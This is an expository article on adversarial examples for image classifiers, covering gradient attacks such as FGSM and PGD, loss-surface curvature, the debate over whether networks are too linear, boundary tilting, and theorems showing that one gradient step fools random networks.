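# Local Linearity and Curvature of the Loss Surface as Explanations of Adversarial Examples and Their Transfer

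## Gradients, curvature and attacks on classifiers

An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberately chosen change that makes a machine-learning model misclassify it. Typically, an image classifier that labels a photograph correctly mislabels it after an attacker changes its pixels by amounts too small for a person to notice. The US standards agency NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, dates attacks of this kind on linear spam filters to 2004. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, where they reported fooling every network they studied on every image they tried.

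Many methods for finding these perturbations use the model's derivatives. The attacker computes the direction in which the model's error rises fastest and moves the image that way, as if the error changed linearly around the image. The error surface is actually curved, and how much it curves over the distance the attacker may move the image affects how well this step works. Curvature is also relevant to why adversarial examples exist (one well-known explanation is that networks are too linear) and why a perturbation computed on one network often fools another. Nearly all the evidence comes from image classifiers.

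### The loss, the budget and transfer

A classifier maps an input x, a list of n numbers, to one of several labels. The length n is 784 for a greyscale image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and 3,072 for a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10, a collection with ten classes. A neural network computes one score per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. The loss L(x) measures how wrong the result is. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label. It is zero when that probability is one and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes x to raise it.

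Without a limit on the size of the perturbation d, the attack would be trivial. The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest size allowed for d in a stated norm. In the max norm, the size of d is the largest change to any single pixel value. In the Euclidean norm, it is the square root of the summed squares of the changes. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) justified the max norm in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* by the precision of digital images. Eight-bit images discard anything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier has no good reason to react when every pixel changes by less than that.

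A max-norm bound limits perturbations to a cube around the image, while a Euclidean bound limits them to a ball. A perturbation that changes all n pixel values by ε has Euclidean length ε√n, so on CIFAR-10 the corners of the cube are about 55 times as far from the centre as the middle of each face.

Computing derivatives requires access to the model, and NIST classes attacks with this access as white-box. An attacker without it can compute the perturbation on a surrogate model and apply it to the target model. The perturbation transfers if it fools the target. Szegedy and colleagues measured transfer on MNIST between two networks that made no errors on their training images. One had two hidden layers of 200 units, and the other had two of 100. Perturbations that always fooled the larger network made the smaller one err on 20.3% of the images, while those that always fooled the smaller network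 made the larger one err on 6.6%. Random noise of larger average size caused no errors in either network, so the transfer, though partial and uneven, was not simply the result of disturbing the images.

### One step along the gradient

The second-order Taylor expansion approximates the loss near x:

L(x + d) ≈ L(x) + g·d + ½ dᵀHd

L(x) is the loss at the unchanged image. The vector g is the input gradient, whose i-th entry is the rate at which the loss rises as pixel i increases. The product g·d is the sum of each pixel's change times the matching entry of g, which is how much the loss would rise if its surface were linear.

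H is the input Hessian, the n-by-n matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for pixel i changes as pixel j changes. The term ½ dᵀHd sums these effects over all pairs of pixels. The loss is above the linear approximation L(x) + g·d when this term is positive and below it when the term is negative. Curvature here means how fast the input gradient changes as the input moves, and Hd is that change for a small move d. Local linearity is how closely L(x) + g·d matches the true loss within the budget.

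Suppose the attacker drops the curved term and maximises g·d in the max-norm cube. The sum g₁d₁ + g₂d₂ + … has no interaction between pixels, and each dᵢ may lie anywhere from −ε to ε. Each product is therefore largest when dᵢ has the full size ε and the same sign as gᵢ. The answer is

d = ε sign(g)

and the predicted rise is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues. It costs one gradient computation.

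A Euclidean budget limits the length of the whole perturbation d to ε, so a larger change to one pixel leaves less for the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g·d is at most ‖g‖‖d‖, where ‖·‖ is Euclidean length, and reaches that value only when d points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation is therefore d = εg/‖g‖, and the predicted rise in the loss is ε‖g‖. This changes each pixel in proportion to its slope, whereas FGSM changes every pixel with a non-zero slope by the same amount. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, derived both perturbations from one formula that covers a family of norms. A later paper, *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization* (2019), gives the same solution for any linear function. At one end of the family, where the budget limits the sum of absolute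 changes, the attacker can put the entire change into the steepest pixel.

FGSM can find the exact worst-case perturbation even where the loss is curved. Goodfellow and colleagues give the example of logistic regression, a classifier with a single weight vector w. Its loss is curved, but it depends on the image only through w·x and either always rises or always falls as w·x increases, so the corner of the cube that is best for the linear part is also best for the loss. On MNIST threes and sevens, FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised such a model's error from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM requires the signs of the slopes to stay the same throughout the cube, which is a weaker condition than linearity.

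### A two-pixel example

Take an image with two pixels, gradient g = (1, 0.2), and a Hessian with zeros on the diagonal and −2 off it. The change in loss is then exactly

d₁ + 0.2d₂ − 2d₁d₂

Both slopes are positive, so FGSM moves both pixels up, to the corner (+,+). The table compares that corner with (+,−), where the second pixel moves down.

| Budget ε | (+,+): linear forecast | (+,+): true rise | (+,−): linear forecast | (+,−): true rise |
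|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.055 | 0.04 | 0.045 |
| 0.1 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.90 |

At ε = 0.05, FGSM picks the better corner and its forecast is nearly right. At ε = 0.1, the two corners tie. At ε = 0.5, FGSM achieves a rise of 0.1 when 0.9 was possible. The surface, gradient and Hessian are the same in all three rows. Doubling the perturbation doubles the linear term but quadruples the curved one, so the curved term is always larger once ε is large enough. Whether a network is locally linear therefore depends on the perturbation budget.

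The tie at 0.1 occurs because the slope for the second pixel, 0.2 − 2d₁, changes sign once the first pixel has moved by more than 0.1. Past that point, increasing the second pixel lowers the loss, although the second component of the gradient at the original image is positive. At the FGSM corner for ε = 0.5, the gradient is (0, −0.8). Gradient alignment, the cosine of the angle between two input gradients, is a common measure of this change in direction. Between the original image and this corner it is about −0.2, so the two gradients are slightly more than a right angle apart.

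### Many small steps

The obvious remedy is to take a shorter step, compute the gradient again, and repeat. Projected gradient descent (PGD) does this. In the max-norm form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made a standard tool, each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α sign(∇L(xₜ)))

Here ∇L(xₜ) is the input gradient at the current point, α is the step size, and Π returns the result to the nearest point inside the budget. (The method is called descent because it descends on the negative of the loss.) For the max norm, Π clips each pixel's total change to the range from −ε to ε, which the tutorial chapter *From adversarial examples to training robust models* implements as a single clamp operation. FGSM is PGD with one step of size ε from the original image. Each PGD step still relies on a linear approximation of the loss, but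 only over the distance α.

In the two-pixel example with ε = 0.5 and α = 0.2, PGD first moves in the same direction as FGSM, to (0.2, 0.2). The loss's slope along the second pixel is already negative there, so PGD reverses direction on that pixel and moves to (0.4, 0), (0.5, −0.2), (0.5, −0.4) and finally (0.5, −0.5). It thus reaches the best corner, and the full rise of 0.9, using five gradients. PGD gets the information it needs about curvature from how the gradient changes between steps, without computing H.

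Real networks show the same gap between one-step and multi-step attacks. In *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues attacked an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network with a max-norm budget of 4/255. The network still classified 38.0% of images correctly under FGSM, but only 0.5% under seven steps of PGD and 0.2% under twenty. Mądry and colleagues also found, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, that PGD's perturbations correlated less with the original gradient as the budget grew, and some even pointed against it.

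PGD can still stop at a local maximum. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points with similar losses. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD, though they allowed that isolated higher peaks might exist.

### Curvature at a point and over a distance

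A network's loss has two Hessians, both widely studied. The weight Hessian describes how the loss curves as training changes the weights and the data stay fixed. The terms "flat minimum" and "sharp minimum" usually refer to this curvature. The input Hessian describes how the loss curves as an attacker changes the image and the weights stay fixed. A minimum that is flat in the weights does not guarantee that the loss is flat around an image. The two matrices also differ in size. For the smaller MNIST network in the transfer experiment above, the input Hessian is 784 by 784, while the weight Hessian has almost 90,000 rows.

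The input Hessian of a photograph is still too large to write out comfortably, since 3,072 inputs already mean more than nine million entries. Most methods need only its product with some direction z, a Hessian-vector product. Automatic differentiation can compute that product exactly in about the time of one gradient, as Singla, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Impacts of High-Order Loss Approximations and Features in Deep Learning Interpretation*, note. The alternative is to subtract two gradients:

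Hz ≈ (∇L(x + hz) − ∇L(x)) / h

This approximation becomes exact as h shrinks to zero, but for the most common type of network, the exact value can be the wrong thing to measure.

That type uses ReLU units, which pass a positive number through unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. As long as no unit switches on or off, the network is a chain of matrix multiplications, and its logits are a linear function of the image, Wᵀx + b. Their Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, is therefore zero. This holds almost everywhere, because the points where some unit switches make up a set of zero volume.

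The loss is a different matter, because softmax and the logarithm bend what the network left straight. Write p for the vector of class probabilities and Y for the vector with a one at the correct label and zeros elsewhere. *Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) gives the closed forms

g = W(p − Y) and H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

where diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. Singla and colleagues had derived the same Hessian and proved that it is positive semidefinite, meaning that dᵀHd is never negative. Its rank is at most the number of classes, so in most directions it is exactly zero.

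This pointwise curvature often adds little information beyond the gradient. With two classes, the formulas give an H that is a multiple of ggᵀ, so the loss curves only along the gradient. Singla and colleagues proved that this holds approximately for many classes when the network is confident. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the best perturbations under linear and quadratic approximations of the loss, penalising the perturbation's length in both cases. The two perturbations were nearly the same when the network's confidence was high, but differed markedly when it was low.

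The pointwise formula leaves out the kinks, where units switch. For example, two ReLU units can produce a function that equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from there on. Its second derivative is zero everywhere except at the kink, where the slope drops from 1 to 0. Measured from x = 0.5, the gradient difference gives zero curvature with h = 0.1 but −1 with h = 1. A loss can therefore have a positive semidefinite Hessian almost everywhere without being convex, as *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries* (2018) points out.

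Between kinks, the cross-entropy loss of a ReLU network is convex in the image, so it never falls below its linear approximation. If an FGSM step on such a network raises the loss by less than g·d, the step must have crossed at least one kink. The two-pixel Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and −2, and the negative one means it cannot be the Hessian of this loss at any point. However, a network with enough kinks can reproduce its behaviour over a distance.

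Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite h because an attacker moves a finite distance, and the limit h → 0 may capture only very local variations that do not matter to the attack. The measured curvature therefore depends on h, so two papers that use different step lengths may both correctly report different curvature for the same network at the same image.

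## The argument that networks are too linear

Adversarial examples looked paradoxical in 2013 because a network that labels new images almost perfectly ought not to have an error close to nearly every one of them. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that the errors lie in improbable "pockets" of input space, which a test set almost never contains but which are spread so densely that one lies close to virtually every test image. They compared the errors to the rational numbers. A random real number is almost certainly irrational, but there are rational numbers arbitrarily close to it.

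Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, illustrated the pocket explanation with a classifier that tells positive numbers from negative ones. It gets every irrational number right and every rational number wrong, so it makes no errors on numbers picked at random, although each of them has adversarial examples arbitrarily close by. They noted that the analogy does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule. The usual answer was that deep networks are extremely non-linear, and the survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (2020) lists the pocket explanation as the "high non-linearity hypothesis".

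Non-linearity can produce errors close to correctly classified inputs, depending on which non-linear functions the model uses. Barati, Safabakhsh and Rahmati (2021), in *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks*, give a one-dimensional case with two training points, x = 0 labelled negative and x = 1 labelled positive. Under their formula, a classifier built from Chebyshev polynomials up to degree three outputs the sign of u(2u² − 1), where u = 2x − 1. This is right at both training points, but it is positive from about x = 0.15 to x = 0.5, where the nearer training point is negative. Chebyshev classifiers of higher degree oscillate more. A classifier built from Bernstein polynomials changes sign only once, at the midpoint, whatever its degree.

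The 2013 experiments already contained evidence that adversarial examples do not require non-linearity. Szegedy and colleagues attacked softmax regression, a single linear layer followed by softmax, on MNIST. With light weight decay (a penalty on large weights), an average change of 0.062 per pixel, on a scale from 0 to 1, reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero. For two networks with two hidden layers, the figures were 0.058 and 0.065. Stronger weight decay raised the figure for softmax regression to 0.1 and then 0.14, but also raised its test error from 7.4% to 9.4% and then 20%.

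"Intriguing properties of neural networks" also reports upper bounds on how much each layer of AlexNet, an eight-layer ImageNet classifier, can magnify a change in its input. The bounds range from 2.75 to 11 per layer and multiply to roughly 790,000 for the whole network. ReLU units cannot magnify a change, so any magnification comes from the linear maps between them. These upper bounds do not prove that any adversarial example exists.

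### Many small changes that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the pocket explanation had things backwards, and that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear. Their argument begins with a single linear unit whose activation is w·x. A perturbation d changes the activation by w·d. Under a max-norm budget, the largest change comes from d = ε sign(w), by the same reasoning that gives FGSM. Every pixel then pushes in the same direction, and if the n weights have mean absolute size m, the activation moves by

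ε × m × n

The budget ε limits each pixel separately, so it stays the same as the image gets larger, while the sum grows with n.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has n = 150,528 values. If m = 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the aligned perturbation changes the activation by only 0.00007 per value, but by about 10.5 in total. This ε is the size of the smallest bit of an 8-bit image on the input scale of GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled at this budget. If the signs of the perturbation are random instead, most of the contributions cancel, and with weights of equal size the typical change is εm√n, or about 0.027. The aligned perturbation therefore has √n times the effect, here 388 times, although neither perturbation changes any value by more than ε. This explains why random noise almost never produces adversarial examples, which had made them seem confined to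 rare pockets of the input space.

Goodfellow and colleagues called the effect "accidental steganography" because a linear unit responds to whatever in the image matches its weights, even when other patterns are much stronger.

The argument extends from one unit to a deep network by appealing to how people design networks. ReLU units are piecewise linear, and so are maxout units, which output the largest of several linear functions. Engineers choose these units to make training easier, and they tune networks of S-shaped sigmoid units to stay mostly in the range where the curve is nearly straight. Goodfellow and colleagues inferred that models that are easy to optimise can also be easily fooled by small perturbations.

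"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" does not attribute the vulnerability to depth. A network with a hidden layer can in principle represent a function that is constant around each training image and still gives different images different labels, which a linear model cannot do. According to the paper, nothing in ordinary training favors such a function.

### The experiments of 2014

Goodfellow and colleagues tested the idea by attacking several kinds of model with FGSM. The table gives the error on the perturbed test images and, where they reported it, the average confidence of the wrong answers.

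| Model | Data and budget | Error | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 91.1% | – |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 97.5% | – |
| RBF network | MNIST, ε = 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, ε = 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

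The experiments on the ensemble and the generative model were designed to rule out rival explanations. If adversarial examples came from the quirks of individual networks, averaging twelve networks should have helped, but it barely did. The generative model, which was trained to represent the images as well as their labels, was no more robust.

These budgets are larger than they look. On MNIST, 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, so the change is easy to see. Goodfellow and colleagues defended it on the grounds that MNIST pixels are almost all either ink or blank paper, so people can still read the digits easily. The CIFAR-10 budget applies to preprocessed pixels with a standard deviation of about 0.5. Goodfellow and colleagues' argument based on the precision of digital images doesn't apply to either budget.

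They also took one image of a 4 and tracked the maxout network's ten logits as they increased ε along the attack direction. The logits formed straight segments, and the network misclassified the image over wide, continuous ranges of ε. A maxout network is piecewise linear by construction, so straight segments would appear along any line. The ranges of error are more informative, because the analogy with the rational numbers implies that errors would occur only at scattered points. One image is weak evidence, but Barati and colleagues cite later work that also found dense regions of adversarial examples.

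The RBF network was the contrast case, since each of its units responds strongly only near a stored centre. FGSM still made it wrong on 55.4% of images, but its confidence on those mistakes averaged 1.2%, against 60.6% on unperturbed images. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" in the weak sense that they have low confidence when fooled. They also tried deeper models with quadratic units, but every one that was non-linear enough to resist the attack had high training error. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of non-linearity, since the non-linear models were also worse classifiers.

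A linear model's score keeps growing as an input moves away from the data, so the model should be confident even on inputs that resemble no real image. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested MNIST classifiers on Gaussian noise, the maxout network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35% of the samples. Softmax regression did so for 59.8% and the RBF network for none.

Training on FGSM examples reduced a maxout network's error under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, though its confidence on the examples it still misclassified was 81.4%. Training on random noise of the same maximum size hardly helped, leaving the error at 86.2% for noise of exactly ±ε per pixel and 90.4% for noise drawn uniformly between those values. The difference arises because noise with a mean of zero leaves w·x unchanged on average and seldom points in the direction that increases the network's error.

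### Whether high dimension is to blame

The formula εmn gives the change in the activation but not the size of the original activation, w·x, which the attacker has to overturn. Tanay and Griffin objected that w·x also grows in proportion to n if the pixels and weights keep the same distribution, so the ratio of the change to the original activation stays constant.

To test this, they enlarged MNIST threes and sevens from 28 by 28 to 200 by 200 pixels by interpolation and added a little noise. On each version they trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), which separates the classes with a flat boundary that leaves a wide margin. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Making them misclassify 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of Euclidean length 4.6 on the small images and 31 on the large ones. Dividing each length by the square root of the number of pixels gives a typical change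 of about 0.16 per pixel in both cases, so increasing the dimension more than fiftyfold gave the attacker almost no advantage.

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, made a different correction to the formula, to account for the weight size m depending on n. Under standard initialisation, a unit with n inputs has weights of typical size 1/√n, so that signals keep the same strength from layer to layer. Substituting 1/√n for m turns εmn into ε√n. In the example above, each weight would be about 0.0026, and the aligned change would fall from 10.5 to 2.7. Doubling the width and height of an image then doubles the effect, rather than quadrupling it as in the original formula.

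They proved that the same √n law holds at initialisation for deep ReLU networks made of fully connected and convolutional layers, almost regardless of architecture. The proof does not cover residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output, and its assumptions about the weights fail once training starts. So they also tested trained networks, enlarging CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels. Accuracy did not depend on image size. The average sum of absolute slopes, which determines the linear estimate of how much FGSM raises the loss, grew in proportion to √n, and vulnerability to PGD grew with it.

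Both experiments enlarged small images, but their results differed. A likely reason is that copied pixels add no new information, so a classifier can average the copies and be no more fragile than before. The SVM was heavily regularised (training strongly penalised large weights), and its weight pattern looked much the same at both sizes. The convolutional networks did not average the copies under ordinary training. When Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained them against PGD, the dependence on image size weakened and eventually disappeared, as if the networks were first shrinking the images back to their original size. Higher dimension lets an attacker combine more small changes, but their total effect depends on the weights learned in training.

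### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin also found a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. They made two classes of 100 by 100 images in which the left half is random noise and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. An SVM trained on 5,000 images of each class ignored the left half and weighted the right half evenly. An attacker following the gradient has to turn the right half grey to cross the boundary, and at that point a person would also be unsure of the class. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, so something besides linearity must account for adversarial examples.

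They propose that adversarial examples arise from the angle of the decision boundary. Real images occupy a small part of input space and vary little in many directions. A boundary can tilt along one of those directions and still separate the classes, while passing very close to the images.

A two-dimensional example shows how a boundary can classify all the data correctly and still lie very close to the class centres. Suppose the centres of two classes are at −1 and +1 on a horizontal axis and the data do not vary vertically. A vertical boundary through the midpoint is at distance 1 from each centre. If the boundary is rotated by 89 degrees about the midpoint, it still classifies every data point correctly, but its distance from each centre falls to cos 89°, or about 0.017. The shortest path from either centre to the boundary is now almost vertical, a direction in which the data do not vary.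 In a space of thousands of dimensions, random noise would rarely point in such a direction.

The data need not be completely flat in the tilted direction. Tanay and Griffin considered normally distributed data whose spread along that direction is a thousandth of the spread across the boundary. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the classification of only 0.2% of the data. If the direction is also perpendicular to the line joining the class means, the tilt shrinks the distance from those means to the boundary by a factor of about six.

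They measured tilt as the angle from the nearest-centroid classifier, which assigns an image to the class with the closer mean. For an SVM trained on the MNIST threes and sevens, the angle grew from about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation to 83 with the weakest. Test error was lowest at an intermediate level of regularisation, so the most accurate SVM had some tilt. Below that level, the SVM overfitted to accidents of the training set. It put more weight on directions of low variance, and the perturbations that fooled it became faint and noisy.

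Tanay and Griffin got the same result with the black-and-white images once they replaced 5% of them with pure noise. A regularised SVM tilted by about 3 degrees. An unregularised SVM fitted every corrupted training image, tilted by 87 degrees and became vulnerable to barely visible adversarial perturbations.

This also weakens another of their objections. They argued that linear models are a poor guide to deep ones, because fooling a linear classifier on MNIST takes a visible change that resembles the average image of a 3 minus the average image of a 7, while fooling GoogLeNet takes an invisible, noise-like pattern. But their own unregularised SVM is linear, and the same kind of invisible, noise-like pattern fools it.

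They conjectured that overfitting causes a non-linear version of tilting in deep networks, but did not test this on a deep network. Consistent with the conjecture, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later found that input gradients shrank on the training images and grew on the test images as training went on, and that stopping early made networks less vulnerable. But Szegedy and colleagues had earlier found that some adversarial examples also fool networks trained on entirely separate images, which would be odd if each network were fitting chance patterns in its own training set.

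Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, give an exact condition that covers most of this. They suppose that the true label depends on v·x for some vector v, while the trained classifier uses w·x. They consider only perturbations that leave v·x unchanged, so the correct answer cannot change. Let w⊥ be the part of w at right angles to v. Under a Euclidean budget, a perturbation that flips the classifier's label exists if and only if

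ε‖w⊥‖ ≥ |w·x|

The left side is the most the attacker can move the score without changing what determines the true label, and the right side is how far the score has to move. If w points exactly along v, the left side is zero and the attack fails at any budget, as happened with the black and white half-images.

Dimension matters in this model when the data are spread evenly in all directions. One example has Gaussian inputs with a typical length of 1 and a classifier whose weights have a correlation of 0.5 with the true weights. For a perturbation a tenth as long as the input, the model's formula gives an attack success rate of about 22% in 10 dimensions and 99% in 1,000. With such data, the pixels' contributions to w·x have random signs and largely cancel, so for weights of fixed size the activation grows only like √n, and the attacker's aligned change grows faster. In Tanay and Griffin's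 enlarged digits, neighbouring pixels repeat each other, so the activation grows as fast as the attacker's change.

Vilucchio and colleagues also show that a classifier is more vulnerable when w⊥ lies along directions of low variance, as the tilting account would have it. But bad regularisation is not the only source of w⊥. With a limited amount of data for each dimension, even the best possible estimate of the true weights is slightly off in their setting, so some vulnerability remains however well one trains. (They note an exception for sparse or discrete weights, where exact recovery is sometimes possible.)

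### Sufficient, main cause, or a way to find them

The debate about linearity mixes up three claims: that linear behaviour is enough to produce adversarial examples, that it is the main reason deep networks have them, and that a linear approximation is enough to find them.

Linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to produce adversarial examples if the model's weights also differ from the true distinction between the classes. Goodfellow and colleagues were right that a linear model "can have adversarial examples" if its input has enough dimensions, but their claim that linear behaviour in high-dimensional spaces is sufficient leaves out the condition on the weights and is too strong. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) takes Tanay and Griffin's counterexample to show that the linearity hypothesis does not generalise, but the counterexample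 refutes only the claim without that condition. Trained classifiers rarely match the true distinction exactly, so the condition excludes few of them.

The 2014 experiments could not settle whether linearity is the main cause in deep networks. Deep models may fail for a different reason than linear models do, particularly since Barati and colleagues' polynomials fail through non-linearity alone. Comparisons by depth give conflicting results. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* cites work by Tabacof and Valle in which shallow classifiers were more susceptible than deep ones. It presents this as a difficulty for the linear hypothesis, but the finding looks more like support, since shallow models are usually more linear. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* reports a finding that weak shallow networks are about as susceptible as deep ones.

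*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tested linearity and another possible cause, the requirement that a classifier's output probabilities sum to one. Each seemed to make networks confident in their mistakes, but neither alone appeared to explain the loss of accuracy under attack. Together they had a stronger effect. According to *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2020), there was still little evidence for the linear hypothesis on large networks six years after it was published. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) even reports that networks are less linear along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

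The best evidence in favour comes from Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, who trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of gradient penalty and adversarial training, then compared each network's average gradient size with its vulnerability to PGD. The networks fell almost on a single curve regardless of training method, and the researchers concluded that vulnerability is largely a first-order effect. This supports the 2014 explanation only to a limited extent, because a large gradient means that the loss is steep, and a steep loss can still curve. The perturbations were also limited to 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3/255, and every smooth function is nearly linear over a short enough distance. At 4/255, the network that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues attacked did far worse under PGD than under FGSM, a gap that a linear loss would not produce.

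The high error rates under FGSM show that a linear approximation is often enough to find adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues counted them as evidence for the linear explanation as a whole, but FGSM can also succeed on a curved loss. In the two-pixel example at ε = 0.5, it picks a corner far from the best one, and even such a corner is enough to cause an error if the image was already close to being misclassified.

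## Networks in which one gradient step provably works

Networks are easier to analyse before training, when their weights are random. Theorems published since 2020 show that very small perturbations change the decisions of most networks with random weights, and most of the proofs work by showing that the network is nearly linear around the input.

Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, give the simplest version of the argument. Their network has one hidden layer of k units and a single output, whose sign is the predicted class:

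f(x) = (a₁ψ(w₁·x) + … + aₖψ(wₖ·x)) / √k

The activation function ψ is either ReLU or a smooth function. Each aᵢ is +1 or −1 at random, and the n entries of each weight vector wᵢ are independent Gaussians with variance 1/n, so wᵢ has length about 1. The input x has length √n, as it would if all its entries were about 1 in size. A random network has no true labels, so an adversarial example is a point where f has the opposite sign from f(x) and whose distance from x is small compared with √n. These proofs use the gradient of f rather than of the loss, but with two classes and cross-entropy the two gradients lie along the same line.

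### From a random linear function to a network

A small gradient step can reverse the sign of a random linear function w·x. The vector w has length about 1 and the n-dimensional input x has length √n, but their directions are unrelated, so w·x is typically about 1 in size rather than √n. Moving x by slightly more than |w·x| along w, in the direction that reduces |w·x|, reverses the sign. For a 224 by 224 colour image, the input has length 388 and the step has length about 1.

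Bubeck and colleagues prove that the network behaves in the same way. Each term aᵢψ(wᵢ·x) is of order one and has a random sign, so the sum of the k terms has size about √k, and dividing by √k leaves an output of order one. Because of the same cancellation, the gradient's length is also of order one (about 0.7 for ReLU). If the gradient also stays nearly the same within a ball of constant radius around x, f changes at a nearly constant rate along the step, and a step of constant length is enough to flip its sign. For instance, if the gradient changes by at most a tenth of its length, a step that would change f by 2 under a constant gradient changes it by between 1.8 and 2.2.

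Curvature matters only because the gradient must stay nearly the same within that ball. The function can be very complicated at distances comparable to √n without affecting the result.

### Bounding the curvature

For a smooth activation function ψ, the second derivative of f along a unit direction u is the sum of aᵢ(wᵢ·u)²ψ″(wᵢ·x) over i, divided by √k. Each (wᵢ·u)² is about 1/n, because a fixed direction accounts for about one nth of a random vector's squared length. The random signs cancel again, so the curvature along u is about 1/n.

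However, the attacker moves along the gradient, which depends on the weights, so the proof needs a bound that holds for all directions at once. The curvature in the worst direction may reach about 1/√n, ignoring logarithmic factors, so a step of length R changes the gradient by at most about R/√n.

This method fails for ReLU because second derivatives miss the kinks. Bubeck and colleagues instead compare gradients at two points a finite distance apart and count the units that switch on or off between them. A step of length R changes wᵢ·x by about R/√n, so only units whose input was already close to zero can switch.

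On an input the size of a CIFAR-10 image, a step of length 1 at right angles to x turns the input by about one degree, which switches about 0.6% of the units on or off. Their contributions to the gradient have random signs and together change it by about 0.08, compared with its length of 0.7. As n grows, this change shrinks only in proportion to 1/n^(1/4), more slowly than for a smooth activation function.

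To cover every possible step, the proof checks a fine grid of points and then bounds how much the gradient can change between them. Up to about 4n units may switch within a short distance of a grid point, and together they change the gradient by about √(n/k), again ignoring logarithms. The ReLU theorem therefore requires a hidden layer wider than the input.

### Depth, width and activation

Daniely and Schacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, had earlier shown that in deeper networks the gradient never becomes shorter than some constant within a ball of radius about √(log n). An attacker who follows the gradient in tiny steps therefore makes progress until the output's sign flips, even if the gradient changes direction along the way. The proof requires each layer to be much narrower than the one before. A random matrix from many dimensions to few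 can still produce every output direction after ReLU has set a large share of its inputs to zero, so the gradient cannot vanish.

Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, removed the condition that layers shrink and proved that one step is enough at any fixed depth. They split the change in the gradient into one term per layer. The size of each term depends on the narrowest earlier layer, which limits how many dimensions the image of the ball around x can have in later layers. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because a random ReLU network whose depth grows like a power of n can compute a nearly constant function with no sign change.

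The constants in this theorem are far from practical. For one hidden layer, the proof requires the narrowest layer, counting the input, to have a width of at least the 240th power of a constant times the logarithm of the largest width. If that constant is 1 and the widest layer has a million units, the narrowest would need more than 10²⁷⁰ units.

The evidence for networks of ordinary size comes from experiments by Bubeck and colleagues. With one hidden layer and both n and k above 50, a step along the gradient flipped the output's sign for all 10,000 combinations of network and input. They allowed steps of up to 20 times the gradient, which in 50 dimensions can be longer than the input, so the flip rate doesn't establish that the perturbations were small. But the average step needed stayed about the same as n grew, while the input's length grew like √n. Networks with up to six hidden layers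 behaved similarly, though they needed larger n and k to reach 100%.

These proofs required the width to be less than exponential in n, so they also left open whether extremely wide networks might be safer. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) showed that such networks are not safer. Its proof needs f to be nearly linear only along the gradient, not throughout a ball. The gradient at x depends on the first-layer weights partly through their products with x, while the part of the weights that acts at right angles to x remains random. Montanari and Wu use this to work out how f(x) and the output after the step vary together. In their most general theorem, the step may have to grow with n, but arbitrarily slowly.

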